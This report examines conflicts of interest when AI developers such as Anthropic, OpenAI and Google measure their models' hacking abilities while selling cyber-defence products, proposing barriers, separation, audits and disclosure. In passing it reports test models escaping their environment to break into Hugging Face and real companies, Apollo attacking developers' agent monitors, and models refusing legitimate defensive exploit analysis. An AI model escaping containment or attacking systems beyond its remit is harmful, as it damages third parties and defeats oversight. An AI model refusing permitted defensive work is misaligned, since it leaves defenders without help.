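# Independent Auditing and Information Barriers Between AI Threat Research and Commercial Defence

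## The conflict of interest and the four remedies

Threat research on artificial intelligence (AI) investigates what harm an AI system could do or enable. Some organisations that do this research also sell protection against the harm they study, so customers, regulators and the public have to rely on a seller's account of how large the danger is. The same problem arose earlier in investment banks, credit rating agencies and accounting firms, where the remedies tried were information barriers, structural separation, independent audit and disclosure.

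Anthropic, the US company that develops the Claude models, provided an AI example of this arrangement in April 2026, when it announced a danger it had measured itself and put a means of defence on sale. It had trained a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, and used it to look for weaknesses in widely used software. *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. On Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, the model had combined several flaws to get from an ordinary user account to complete control of the machine. Anthropic kept the model from general release and offered it to selected organisations so that they could repair their own software first. It promised up to $100 million in usage credits, after which the model would cost $25 per million tokens (fragments of text) read and $125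 per million written.

A vulnerability is a flaw in software or hardware that lets someone do what its owner did not intend, such as read private files or crash a machine. An exploit is a method or piece of code that takes advantage of the flaw. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's developers do not yet know about, so no repair, or patch, exists. Capability evaluation means testing whether a model can do a particular thing, often a dangerous one, and how reliably. Testers may use a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks for comparing models, or red-teaming, in which people play the adversary and probe the system for weaknesses. Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues (2024), in *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards*, note that a benchmark costs little to run once it exists. Red-teaming costs more but can reveal more, partly because nobody can put sensitive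 questions, such as those about biological weapons, into a public test.

### What makes a conflict of interest

Davis and Johnston, in *Conflict of Interest in Four Professions*, trace the modern sense of "conflict of interest" in American law to a 1949 court case, and they found no ordinary English dictionary with an entry for the term before 1971. Professions still use it differently, which may be because it is so recent. In this report, a conflict of interest is a situation in which a secondary interest, such as sales, could distort a judgement that others rely on, whether or not it does.

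In threat research, the judgement is usually about how dangerous a model is, and to whom. Anthropic, for instance, estimated in *Expanding Project Glasswing* that for most of its partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. A government or an insurer might act on such an estimate but would find it hard to check. The US Department of Defense has contracted AI companies to forecast the dangers of future models, including their own. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, objected that trusting companies to report the risks of their own products is a conflict of interest.

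The secondary interest is most often money. The National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest*, written by a US committee on medicine, also includes professional advancement, recognition and favours to friends. Rules focus on money because it is easier to measure, but the committee did not consider it necessarily more corrupting than the other interests. Most secondary interests are legitimate. A security company should want sales, and this becomes a problem only when sales influence its findings more than accuracy does.

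In *Commentary On Boundary Between Professional Engineering Society and State Licensing Board*, Davis defines a conflict of interest chiefly by its tendency to impair judgment. A person who should judge on someone else's behalf has a tie that makes him less likely to judge correctly. Saying that a researcher has a conflict of interest therefore doesn't accuse her of wrongdoing. She may say that she has never shaded a result, and she may be right. The National Academies committee answered that outsiders can rarely establish a person's motives, that a serious attempt would be slow and intrusive, and that an interest can influence people without their noticing.

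Most people who rely on an expert cannot judge her results, and those who can may manage it only after the damage is done. It is therefore not enough for a researcher to ask readers to judge her results and ignore her employer's income. The problem is especially serious in threat research, where a bank cannot repeat a test on a model it cannot access.

Davis and Johnston write that every lawyer meets conflicts of interest from time to time, and that the profession censures a lawyer who takes on a client without dealing with the conflict. The *Guidelines for Managing Conflict of Interest in the Public Sector*, from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), classify a conflict as misconduct or even corruption once a private interest has actually compromised an official's work.

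Conflicts also vary in severity. To assess them, the National Academies committee would ask how large the secondary interest is, how long and close the relationship is, and how much discretion the person has. It would also ask how much harm a biased judgement could do and to whom the person answers. Threat researchers have a lot of discretion, because they choose the tasks, the number of attempts, the score that counts as dangerous and, often, what to publish. A biased judgement could also do widespread harm, since a wrong rating affects everyone who runs the software in question.

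### Actual, potential and perceived conflicts

Under the OECD guidelines, a conflict of interest is actual when an official has a private interest that could improperly influence their current duties. It is potential when the interest exists but the duty may come later. It is apparent, or perceived, when outsiders think there is a conflict but none exists; according to OECD slides (2026), the observer must be a reasonable one. By these definitions, an AI company that rates cyber threats and sells cyber defence has an actual conflict. A testing laboratory that plans to sell a protective product next year has a potential one. An evaluator whom journalists wrongly believe to own shares in a security vendor has a perceived one.

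The National Academies committee disliked the contrast between "actual" and "perceived" conflicts. People tend to take "actual" to mean that somebody has already given way, and so dismiss everything else as mere appearance. A loose category of appearances also lets uninformed suspicion pass for a charge. Davis avoids both problems by treating a conflict as merely apparent if the person can show, on request, that the interest does not exist or gives no reason to doubt their judgement. More information resolves an apparent conflict. For an actual conflict, he allows the person to give up the interest, withdraw from the judgement, or obtain the informed consent of the people on whose behalf they judge.

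### Four distortions

A company may overstate a threat to sell protection against it. For example, it might find that its model can break into small test networks with no defenders, then tell hospitals that the model could break into theirs and offer to protect them. Sam Altman, the head of Anthropic's rival OpenAI, made this kind of charge about the Mythos model. According to HotNews.ro's *Sam Altman compară modelul Mythos cu aruncarea unei bombe*, he compared Anthropic to someone who has built a bomb, is about to drop it, and offers the target a shelter for $100 million.

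The charge should be given somewhat less weight. Altman competes with Anthropic, and Punto Informatico's *Sam Altman accusa Anthropic* adds that he and OpenAI have used the same language of danger for years. The $100 million in Anthropic's announcement was credit for its partners, who were to be charged later. A conflict of interest is a reason to check a warning, but it isn't evidence that the warning is false. The maintainers of the software in Anthropic's published examples have since patched the flaws, so at least those flaws were real, and Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* reported alarm among people outside the company.

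A company may also understate a threat to protect its main product. For example, its testers might find that the general-purpose model helps beginners write malicious software, and the company might rate the help as minor because a higher rating would delay the launch. Such a delay can cost a lot of money. In June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to suspend the public release of another model, Fable, over cybersecurity concerns, and the two sides took two weeks to reach an agreement, according to BTPM's *Why did OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI models hack other companies?* (2026).

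A company that would welcome a low result can understate a model's abilities without writing anything false, by settling for a test that misses some of them. Gipiškis and colleagues list ordinary reasons why an evaluation misses an ability: the ability is hard to assess, the test would cost too much, or safety training makes the model refuse a task it could perform.

An AI company with both a general model and a defence product has incentives to overstate and to understate the threat from AI. It benefits from a frightening account when selling the defence product, and from a calming one when discussing its next release with a regulator. These incentives may not cancel out. A sceptical reader can't correct for them by discounting everything the company claims, because the true danger may be larger than the company says.

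The conflict of interest can also affect timing, though less visibly. A company may hold back a finding about a new kind of attack until its defensive product is ready to ship, or never publish it. Some delay is proper. Under coordinated vulnerability disclosure, a researcher tells a product's maker about a flaw privately and publishes it after a fix or a deadline. For many flaws that were still unpatched, Anthropic published a cryptographic hash, a short string computed from the details. The string doesn't reveal the flaw, but once the details are published, anyone can confirm that the company had them when it published the hash. A hash therefore makes a self-serving delay visible afterwards, but it doesn't help if the company never publishes one for the finding.

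The remaining distortion is steering buyers toward the company's own product, which can happen even when every statement about the threat is true. For example, a company's researchers might correctly show that attackers now find flaws faster, and the company might then recommend its automated scanning to a customer who would be safer with more staff to install patches. Which of the two deserves priority is disputed. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Anthropic caused panic that Mythos will expose cybersecurity weak spots*, reported an industry veteran's view that the real problem is fixing flaws rather than finding them.

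### Dual-use risk and honest error

Dual-use risk arises because the same finding helps attackers and defenders. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a public library of AI models and software. BTPM reports that Anthropic's models refused to help Hugging Face with its defence because their safeguards treated analysing an exploit like launching one. Hugging Face used a model from the Chinese company Z.ai instead.

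A charity with nothing to sell would face the same difficulty, because it would have a duty to inform defenders and a duty to keep weapons from attackers, and neither is secondary. The National Academies committee called this a conflict of obligation, to distinguish it from a conflict of interest. The two problems overlap in practice, because dual-use risk is a sound reason to withhold a finding, and a company with a commercial reason for silence can cite it too.

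Honest mistakes can happen without a conflict of interest. After the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had hacked three real companies during tests. It blamed a misunderstanding with the outside firm that had set up the test environments, which were mistakenly connected to the internet. One model attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target and took several hundred rows of data.

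It is hard to see what Anthropic could have gained from this. Still, Gallagher, Manson and Robertson report in *Anthropic, OpenAI cyber failures raise concerns over US national security* that the earliest breach dated from April and that the company noticed only in late July, when OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to review the 141,006 tests it had run. Gregory Allen, a former Pentagon official for AI, remarked that Anthropic found the hacks because it started looking. How hard to look is also a judgement, and a secondary interest could influence it, though neither news report offers evidence that one did here.

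A single error rarely shows whether a commercial interest influenced an evaluation, but a long series of errors might. Evaluations can err in either direction even when nobody intends it. Gipiškis and colleagues note that a benchmark overstates a model's ability when the model has seen the questions in training, and understates it when the test is too narrow. If a company's errors consistently favour its sales, carelessness becomes a poor explanation.

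### Four remedies

An information barrier, also called a firewall or Chinese wall, is a set of rules, systems and supervision that limits what information passes between two units of one organisation. In an AI company it would separate threat research from the commercial defence team, which builds, prices and sells protective products. Sales staff would learn of a finding when customers do and could not press for a more alarming one. Researchers would not know which product the company hopes to launch. The barrier acts most directly on convenient timing, and it also weakens overstatement and steering. When the product team needs a finding early to stop an attack already under way, the barrier has to allow a wall-crossing, which is an approved and logged exception for a named person. The barrier does little about understatement, because the pressure to protect the main product comes from elsewhere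 in the company. It also does little about distortion that starts with the chief executive, who sees both sides.

Structural separation reduces the conflict of interest itself. The company puts threat research and commercial defence in units with separate management, pay and accounts, or transfers one of them to a separate organisation. If nobody in threat research earns more when defence products sell, researchers have less reason to overstate or to steer. They still have a reason to understate if they stay in the same company, because every unit depends on the main product. Moving threat research to a separate organisation would address that too, but the new organisation would need access to models that the companies control. Anthropic has suggested that an independent third-party body might be the ideal home for large cybersecurity projects of this sort in the medium term.

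An independent audit leaves the conflict in place but has an outsider check the result by repeating tests or inspecting records. Of the four remedies, it is arguably the best at catching both overstatement and understatement, because an auditor who reruns an evaluation can find that the company's figure is too high or too low without knowing which interest moved it. An audit can expose late or missing findings only if the auditor can see internal records and is free to publish, and Gipiškis and colleagues warn that auditors may have to keep shortcomings confidential. Steering is harder to catch because recommendations are advice, which leaves little to measure.

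Auditors can have conflicts of their own. A developer may choose its auditor from a narrow circle, and an auditor who hopes for another contract has a motive to be lenient. The OECD guidelines mention accounting firms that audit a client and also sell it consulting. An auditor is independent if it has no ties to the audited party that could influence the audit's scope, findings or publication. As one measure, Gipiškis and colleagues describe giving early access to several auditors whom the developer did not select.

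A company can disclose its interests or its findings. It discloses an interest when it states in a threat report that it sells the product it recommends, which alerts buyers to possible overstatement and steering. It discloses findings when it publishes them to everyone at once on a fixed timetable, which makes it harder to withhold them or choose when to release them. Both kinds of disclosure cost less than the other remedies. But the OECD guidelines state that declaring an interest does not in itself resolve the conflict, and the National Academies committee considered disclosure usually necessary but insufficient. Davis allows informed consent as a remedy, but it requires that the person informed can refuse. A client who learns of his lawyer's conflict can hire another lawyer, whereas a hospital may have nobody else to ask when it learns that the only company able to test a model also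 sells the defence against it.

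## Companies that study AI threats and also sell defences

By late 2026, three of the largest AI developers, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, were measuring how well their own models could attack computer systems and selling defensive products built on those models. Apollo Research, a much smaller company that tests other companies' models, had begun selling a monitoring tool. It has published its rules on conflicts of interest, so its case can be examined in more detail.

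### Anthropic, OpenAI and Google

Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which tests the limits of what the company's models can do, does most of its threat research. In March 2026 Anthropic moved the team into a new unit, the Anthropic Institute, along with two groups that study AI's effects on society and the economy. SiliconANGLE (2026) called the Institute a business unit. The Decoder's *Anthropic launches internal think tank to study AI's impact on society* put its staff at about 30. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, leads it as head of public benefit. Anthropic promised that the Institute would report candidly and said that what it learned would inform how the whole company acts. The announcement described no barrier between the red team and the people who build and sell products.

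The red team published its findings on Mythos Preview on 7 April, the day Anthropic announced the model and Project Glasswing. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) describe putting a program and its source code in an isolated container and asking the model, in a short paragraph, to find a vulnerability. The model ranked the program's files by how likely they were to contain an interesting flaw, then separate copies of it searched the most promising ones. A final copy checked whether each reported flaw was real and worth attention.

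A thousand such runs on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, cost under $20,000 and turned up a 27-year-old flaw that lets an attacker crash the machine remotely. Mythos Preview wrote working exploits for flaws in the Firefox browser 181 times, while an earlier model, Opus 4.6, succeeded only twice in several hundred attempts. In the same post, Carlini and colleagues called for urgent defensive action across the industry.

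Anthropic gave early access to launch partners including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. In June it added about 150 more. Two of the launch partners, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, are security vendors, so they also benefit when customers take the threat seriously.

Weeks later, on 30 April, Anthropic opened Claude Security, a defensive tool that scans a customer's code for flaws and proposes repairs, to its enterprise customers. Anthropic's *Claude Security is now in public beta* (2026) cited Mythos Preview's skill at finding and exploiting flaws, predicted that the next generation of models would be even better, and urged organisations to act now. Meanwhile, CrowdStrike, Microsoft and Palo Alto Networks were building Anthropic's public model into their own security products.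 According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Claude Security now runs on a successor to Mythos Preview, which vetted organisations can also use directly for about a third of the original price.

OpenAI's warnings and product announcements twice came within days of each other. In early August 2026 the company slowed work on its next model, Astra. Engadget's *OpenAI gives Daybreak partners access to a more powerful cybersecurity model* reported that OpenAI could not rule out a dangerous level of hacking ability. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) went further, reporting that the model had reached critical hacking abilities in testing. Days later OpenAI expanded Daybreak, its programme of cyber models and tools for approved defenders. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, it named GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity, which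 ranks above High in the company's own system for grading dangerous capabilities. Two days later it announced $1 billion in subsidised access to Daybreak.

Daybreak has two tiers. Blue gives defenders OpenAI's general models with fewer restrictions on security work, and Red adds models trained specifically for that work. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) introduced GPT-5.6-Cyber, a Red model, and reported that it completed 95% of advanced hacking requests in a test, against 1.5% for the ordinary model. OpenAI designed the test to measure how often a model answers rather than refuses. CyberScoop reported the lower figure as the share of requests in which the ordinary model "succeeded", which makes a difference in refusal rates look like a difference in skill.

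OpenAI also decided for itself how dangerous GPT-5.6-Cyber was, rating it High but not Critical. It offered the model to customers at once and promised to publish a system card later, the document in which a developer reports a model's tests and risks. Buyers therefore had to accept the rating before they could see most of the evidence. OpenAI did publish some unflattering results, such as the new model doing worse than the general one on an internal test of finding and reporting flaws.

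The same announcement described flaws that OpenAI's researchers had found with the model, including two in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs web code and more than 400 in the core of an unnamed operating system. OpenAI presented these findings next to instructions for applying to Daybreak. In September, OpenAI predicted in *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) that AI attacks would become far more widespread within months, and reported 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces and more than 35 partner products and services. Neither announcement described any separation between the researchers who find flaws and the staff who sell access, nor did OpenAI's *Daybreak* page, which also offers the code-scanning product Codex Security.

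Google enlarged its threat-intelligence business when it bought the security firm Mandiant in 2022, and it now restricts its cyber models much as its two rivals do. TechRepublic's *Google Holds Back Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber as CodeMender Enters Preview* (2026) reported in July that only selected partners could use Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber and that Google had begun previews of CodeMender, a tool that finds and repairs flaws. Google later combined CodeMender with a newer model, Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber, in its Fairwind Program. It offered the combination to selected Google Cloud customers, government agencies and security companies, according to its *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises*.

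Google DeepMind (2026), Google's AI laboratory, wrote that the company's Big Sleep team had "independently built" one of the tests for the July model. The team may well work without interference from the model's developers, but both belong to Google, which sells the model. Google DeepMind also compared the model with its competitors on CyberGym, a public benchmark of real software flaws, using scores that the competitors had reported themselves, so each company in the comparison had in effect assessed its own model.

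### Apollo Research

Apollo Research tests whether AI systems scheme, meaning that they covertly pursue goals their developers did not intend. According to *About Apollo*, it ran evaluations for all the major AI laboratories in 2025. In January 2026 it left its host non-profit and became a public benefit corporation, a US for-profit company with a legal commitment to a public purpose. Apollo Research (2026) gave growing demand as the main reason, and expected AI safety to become a large market that it would help to shape. It raised money from investors led by the venture firm 50Y and announced a separate product arm that "productizes the research".

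The product arm's main offering is Watcher, which monitors coding agents, which are AI systems that write and run software with little supervision. Apollo Research's *AI Agent Monitoring* lists Watcher alongside two pilot projects in which Apollo attacked Anthropic's and OpenAI's monitoring systems to find weaknesses. Anthropic's system allows or blocks a coding agent's next action.

These systems and Watcher do related jobs, so Apollo has a commercial interest in what it finds. If it reports that a developer's built-in monitor misses dangerous actions, customers have a reason to buy an outside one. Its researchers may also learn how another company's monitor fails, which would help in designing Watcher. However, Apollo is also helping OpenAI fix the weaknesses it found, which improves a possible alternative to its own product.

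Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) sets out rules for evaluations and for handling sensitive information, and the January announcement added changes to the company's structure. Most of these safeguards limit who can influence a result, and the rest limit who can see which information.

| Safeguard | What it limits | What it leaves open |
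|---|---|---|
| Payment cannot depend on an evaluation's outcome | Influence of the client | A result that helps to sell Watcher |
| No grants or investments from companies Apollo evaluates or expects to evaluate, apart from the evaluation contracts | Influence of the client | Investors who own shares in those companies |
| Staff with a financial interest in a company take no part in evaluating it | Influence of personal holdings | A stake in Apollo's own products |
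| "Mission directors", independent of Apollo and its funders, sit on the board | Influence of investors | Everyday choices about tests |
| A separate product arm | Influence of sales, if pay and management are also separate | Leadership shared by both sides |
| Sensitive information goes to as few people as practical | Information inside Apollo | Whether product staff are among those people |
| New projects start at the highest level of secrecy, and Apollo removes sensitive details from publications | Information reaching outsiders | Findings withheld for commercial reasons |

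The conflict-of-interest rules date from November 2025, two months before Apollo announced its product arm. They cover pressure from the companies that hire Apollo, but not pressure from its own sales. The two rules on information are meant to keep dangerous research from people who could misuse it. Apollo could use the first to stop a client's secrets from reaching the Watcher team, but it has not published a rule that requires this.

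Two of the structural safeguards are also weaker than they look. Mission directors may put the mission ahead of other considerations, but they hold one of the board's three seats now and would hold two of six after a planned expansion. The first mission director is Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster and former OpenAI researcher. The product arm is separate, but Apollo's chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, appears on the staff page under both "Leadership" and "Monitoring & Product", so at least one person with authority over the evaluations also works on the product.

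A complete information barrier would defeat the purpose of an arm that turns research into products. Apollo could share general findings with that arm, such as which instructions make a monitor work well, and withhold what it learns about a particular client's system. This distinction will matter more as Apollo moves from testing monitors externally to working as an embedded evaluator, with deeper access to what clients know. Irregular, another firm that tests models for AI companies, would need a similar rule if it also sold defences.

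### Warnings as advertising

Critics argue that AI companies gain from frightening people even when they have no defensive product to sell. The linguist Emily Bender told the BBC, for its article "Why AI companies want you to be afraid of them", that the warnings were part of a "pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power". Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026) reports that she also said the warnings distract from harm the companies already do, such as environmental damage and the exploitation of workers.

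Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI* (2026) suggests that a frightening system card may be "the best advertising money can’t buy". System cards look like the safety warnings that come with a medicine, but companies publish them voluntarily. The article's example is a story about GPT-4 that the writer Yuval Noah Harari has repeated to the public. OpenAI's system card left out the prompts and interventions of the people running the test, which made the model seem more independent than it was.

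In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) applied the charge to Anthropic. He called Glasswing "a fantastic PR move" and complained that journalists had repeated Anthropic's claims uncritically. He believed that Mythos was no better than other models at finding flaws, and that Anthropic's refusal to release details forced everyone to trust the company. One of his readers pointed out that without those details Schneier could not be sure of his own claim either.

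Carlini and colleagues had conceded part of this in April. More than 99% of the flaws they had found were still unpatched, so they withheld the details and acknowledged that some of their claims were hard to verify. Anthropic's largest numbers therefore reached the public before anyone outside the company could check them. Tests can show whether a model does what the company claims and whether other models do it too, but they can't show why the company issued a warning, because a true warning can also be good advertising.

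### What outside tests found

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which has no security product to sell, ran its own tests of Mythos Preview. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports a 73% success rate on expert-level "capture the flag" tasks, in which a model must break into a system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. No model had completed any task at that level before April 2025. AISI also built a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to take over, which it estimated would take a human expert 20 hours. Mythos Preview took over the whole network in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6, the next best model.

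This is good evidence that the ability is real, at least against weak targets. The simulated network had no active defenders, and the model was not penalised for actions that would have set off alarms. AISI therefore could not tell whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended system. AISI had also built the targets itself, so the tests did not check Anthropic's claim to have found thousands of unknown flaws in widely used software.

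The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had soon reached a similar level in AISI's tests and had also taken over a whole simulated company network, again without active defences. Schneier (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities*, noted in May that GPT-5.5 was already generally available. In June Anthropic was still forecasting that many other companies would have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, though by AISI's measure at least one already did. This supports Anthropic's warning that such abilities would spread, and weakens any suggestion that defenders needed Anthropic's model in particular.

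The AI Security Institute (AISI) had estimated in February that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months. Both models went well beyond that trend, though AISI could not yet say whether a faster trend had begun.

Aisle, which sells automated tools for finding and fixing flaws, challenged Anthropic's claims more directly. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, its chief scientist, Stanislav Fort, tested the flaws Anthropic had showcased on small, cheap models that anyone can download, and reported that they recovered much of the same analysis. He concluded that the system around a model matters more than the model itself. The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* cited his work and a second study as evidence that small models could reproduce most of the showcased analyses.

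The comparison was less equal than that headline suggests, because Aisle's models received the relevant pieces of code, with context and hints, whereas Mythos Preview had searched whole programs. A commenter on *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found* counted 18 correct detections in 18 trials but also 12 false alarms in 18. If a program had 10,000 functions and ten of them were flawed, a tool with those rates would flag all ten and about 6,660 sound ones, and someone would have to check them all.

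*Are Mythos’ Cyber Capabilities Overstated* stresses that finding a flaw is a different task from exploiting it. Aisle's test covered the analysis, but much of the alarm about Mythos Preview came from the exploits it wrote. Fort himself acknowledged that the matter was not settled.

In the comments on that essay, Fort replied that critics were confusing his small experiment with Aisle's full system. He said Aisle had found six previously unknown flaws in curl, a widely used program for transferring data, after Mythos had scanned it and found one. This is stronger evidence for his view because both systems searched real software, though it concerns a single project. Aisle has a commercial interest in this debate too, and its *How Specialized AI Systems Beat Frontier Models at Cybersecurity* uses the small-model results to promote specialised systems like the one it sells.

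Software maintainers provide another check. Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability information, examined the public ledger in which Anthropic records the flaws it reports. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) reports that after almost five months only 2,736 of 26,153 claimed findings were in the ledger. Maintainers had fixed 202. Another 247 were withdrawn or duplicates, and most of the rest were waiting for a fix. Garrity doubted Anthropic's claim that over 90% of its findings were genuine, but too many cases in the ledger are still open to tell whether the claim is true.

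The ledger gives clearer evidence on severity. Where both ratings were available, Claude had rated 91.5% of the flaws high or critical and the maintainers only 51.3%, so maintainers agreed with at most 56% of Claude's high or critical ratings. Agreement had already fallen in Anthropic's own figures. In April, Carlini and colleagues reported that contractors hired by Anthropic had agreed exactly with the model's rating in 89% of 198 cases. In May, Anthropic reported that reviewers had confirmed high or critical severity for 62.4% of 1,752 flaws that the model had rated that way. Independent security firms had assessed most of these flaws.

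These samples and measures differ, and maintainers may have reasons to play down flaws in their own software. But the later and larger samples both suggest that the model overrated severity, and the early claim of thousands of serious flaws depended on its ratings. Anthropic published the May correction itself, along with the number of flaws still unpatched. It used the same post to promote Claude Security.

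## Why one seller for diagnosis and remedy is a problem

The software maintainers who disagreed with Claude's severity ratings could check them by reading their own code, but most customers of a security company cannot. They rely on the seller to tell them how serious their problem is and then pay the same seller to solve it. Economists have studied this arrangement since the 1970s, mostly in car repair and medicine.

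*Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Darby and Karni, 1973) introduced the idea of a credence good, a good or service that the buyer cannot tell whether they needed, even after buying it. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) gives the example of a broken-down car that needs either oil or a new engine. A new engine would fix the car in both cases, so if the mechanic installs one, the owner never learns whether oil would have been enough.

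Security is harder to judge than car repair. A driver usually finds out quickly if a repair was too small, but a company with weak protection may go years without an attack. A company with strong protection often can't tell whether it stopped an attack or nobody tried.

### The argument and its premises

The argument against combining diagnosis and remedy runs as follows:

1. The buyer cannot judge how serious the threat is.
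2. The seller earns more from the larger remedy than from the smaller one.
3. Nothing penalises the seller for supplying a remedy that the buyer did not need.
4. A seller who wants the most profit will therefore recommend the larger remedy, whatever the diagnosis shows.

There is some evidence that the buyer's ignorance matters. Dulleck and Kerschbamer cite a Swiss study in which the average person was a third more likely to have one of seven major operations than a doctor or a member of a doctor's family. Doctors' families may differ from other patients in health, but the result fits the idea that experts sell less treatment to people who can question their advice.

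A seller's profit depends on its margin, which is the price minus the cost. A company has little reason to push an expensive product that barely covers its costs.

Sellers are rarely penalised for selling too large a remedy because customers usually can't tell. In Dulleck and Kerschbamer's model, a customer needs either a small or a large remedy and receives one or the other. The customer discovers a mistake only after needing the large remedy and getting the small one. The other three combinations, including a large remedy for a small problem, leave the customer satisfied. Sellers therefore face complaints, lawsuits and lost business mostly for doing too little. A security company that recommends modest protection before a serious breach may lose its good reputation, so even a fairly honest one may prefer to recommend too much.

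### A numerical example

Suppose that 30% of a security company's customers have a serious flaw and the rest have a minor one. The basic fix works only on minor flaws, sells for 20 and costs the company 10. The full fix works on both, sells for 100 and costs the company 60. The company's margin is therefore 10 on the basic fix and 40 on the full one.

If the company is honest, the average customer pays 0.7 × 20 + 0.3 × 100 = 44. If it recommends the full fix to everyone, each customer pays 100, which is an average overspend of 0.7 × 80 = 56. Of this, 0.7 × 50 = 35 covers the cost of unnecessary work, which benefits nobody, and the remaining 21 is extra profit for the company.

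Economists call this overtreatment. A seller can also overcharge by billing for the full fix and doing only the basic one, or undertreat by leaving a serious flaw unfixed. The table compares these for the average customer.

| What the company does | Customer pays | Work costs | Company keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sells each customer the right fix | 44 | 25 | 19 |
| Sells everyone the full fix | 100 | 60 | 40 |
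| Bills everyone for the full fix but does only what each customer needs | 100 | 25 | 75 |
| Bills everyone for the full fix but does only the basic one | 100 | 10 | 90 |

Overtreatment is the most profitable way to cheat when customers can confirm which fix they received but not whether they needed it. Many security products are like this, because a customer can easily confirm that it has a new monitoring service. If customers can't inspect the work, other ways of cheating are more profitable.

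### When the conclusion fails

The conclusion fails if the company earns the same margin on both fixes. At prices of 29 and 79, it would earn 19 on either fix, and customers given honest advice would still pay 44 on average.

Dulleck and Kerschbamer show that a seller might choose equal margins even without regulation. Customers who realise that everyone gets the full fix for 100 should be just as willing to pay 85 for the basic fix and 135 for the full one if the advice is honest, because the average price is still 100. The company would then keep 75 instead of 40, gaining the 35 it had been wasting on unnecessary full fixes. But the customers would have to know the company's costs and work out its incentives from its prices, which Dulleck and Kerschbamer call a very strong assumption.

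The result also depends on customers being alike. When they differ in risk and one seller has market power, the model predicts that low-risk customers get an honest diagnosis and high-risk customers get the full treatment whether they need it or not. A company with sole control of a powerful AI security model might have such market power over hospitals or electric utilities.

Making the seller liable for solving the problem prevents undertreatment, but overtreatment can still be profitable. Liability prevents both if the seller also charges everyone the same price and cannot turn customers away. At a single price of 44, the seller would make 34 on a basic fix and lose 16 on a full one, so it would never do a full fix unnecessarily. A subscription that covers every repair has a similar effect.

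In practice, liability is hard to enforce. Dulleck and Kerschbamer point out that a badly repaired item may work for a while, then fail for an unrelated reason, and that a customer with a long guarantee may take less care. In security, an attacker might get in two years later with an employee's stolen password, and it would be hard to tell whether the original fix was inadequate.

Verifiable treatment means that the customer can prove which remedy they received, as when a mechanic hands over the replaced part. It prevents overcharging, but not overtreatment unless the seller's margins also remove the incentive to overtreat, because the customer can confirm that a part was replaced without knowing whether it was broken.

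A seller might also behave honestly to protect its reputation. This works best when customers eventually discover cheating, but a customer who bought too much protection has no bad experience to report. Dulleck and Kerschbamer cite models in which reputation improves the market and others in which it harms the market.

### When a separate diagnostician is worth the fee

A customer can instead pay one company to diagnose the problem and another to solve it. If the first company charges a flat fee and sells no remedies, it earns the same whatever it finds. *Credence Goods, Costly Diagnosis, and Subjective Evaluation* (Bester and Dahm, 2014) models a market where payment can depend only on the customer's own report of the result. In that model, hiring separate agents for diagnosis and treatment can always restore the best outcome.

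Separating diagnosis from repair duplicates work, because the company that makes the repair has to learn what the diagnostician already knows. Darby and Karni compared this with surgery and gearbox repair, where it is easier to fix the damage while the patient or the gearbox is open. A security company hired only for the repair would need access to the customer's systems and time to understand the flaw, and one more company would know about it. An AI company that separated its research and product teams would lose time in much the same way.

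Suppose the separate diagnosis costs 15 and the handover another 10. If the original seller recommends the full fix to everyone, separation saves the average customer 56 and costs them 25, a net gain of 31. It also reduces total resource use by 35 − 25 = 10.

If the fee were 30, the customer would still save 16, but the separation would use 5 more in resources than it saved. The customer would be better off only because the seller made less profit.

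These figures assume that the seller cheats at every opportunity. If it oversells to only a share q of the customers with minor flaws, the average saving is 56q. At a total cost of 25, a separate diagnosis saves the customer money only if q is above about 45%, and saves resources only if q is above about 71%. If the seller is mostly honest, it would be cheaper to accept the occasional needless repair or to check a sample of the recommendations.

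The diagnostician can also make mistakes or, like an auditor, have a conflict of interest. The seller of the remedy might pay the diagnostician for referrals, or the client might shop around for a convenient answer, as companies have done with credit ratings.

### Experiments with sellers

In *The Economics of Credence Goods*, Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011) tested the theory on 936 students. In each of 16 rounds, sellers set prices for a cheap and an expensive product, which cost them 2 and 6. Each buyer was equally likely to need either one and did not know which. A product that met the need was worth 10 to the buyer. A buyer or seller who did not trade received 1.6.

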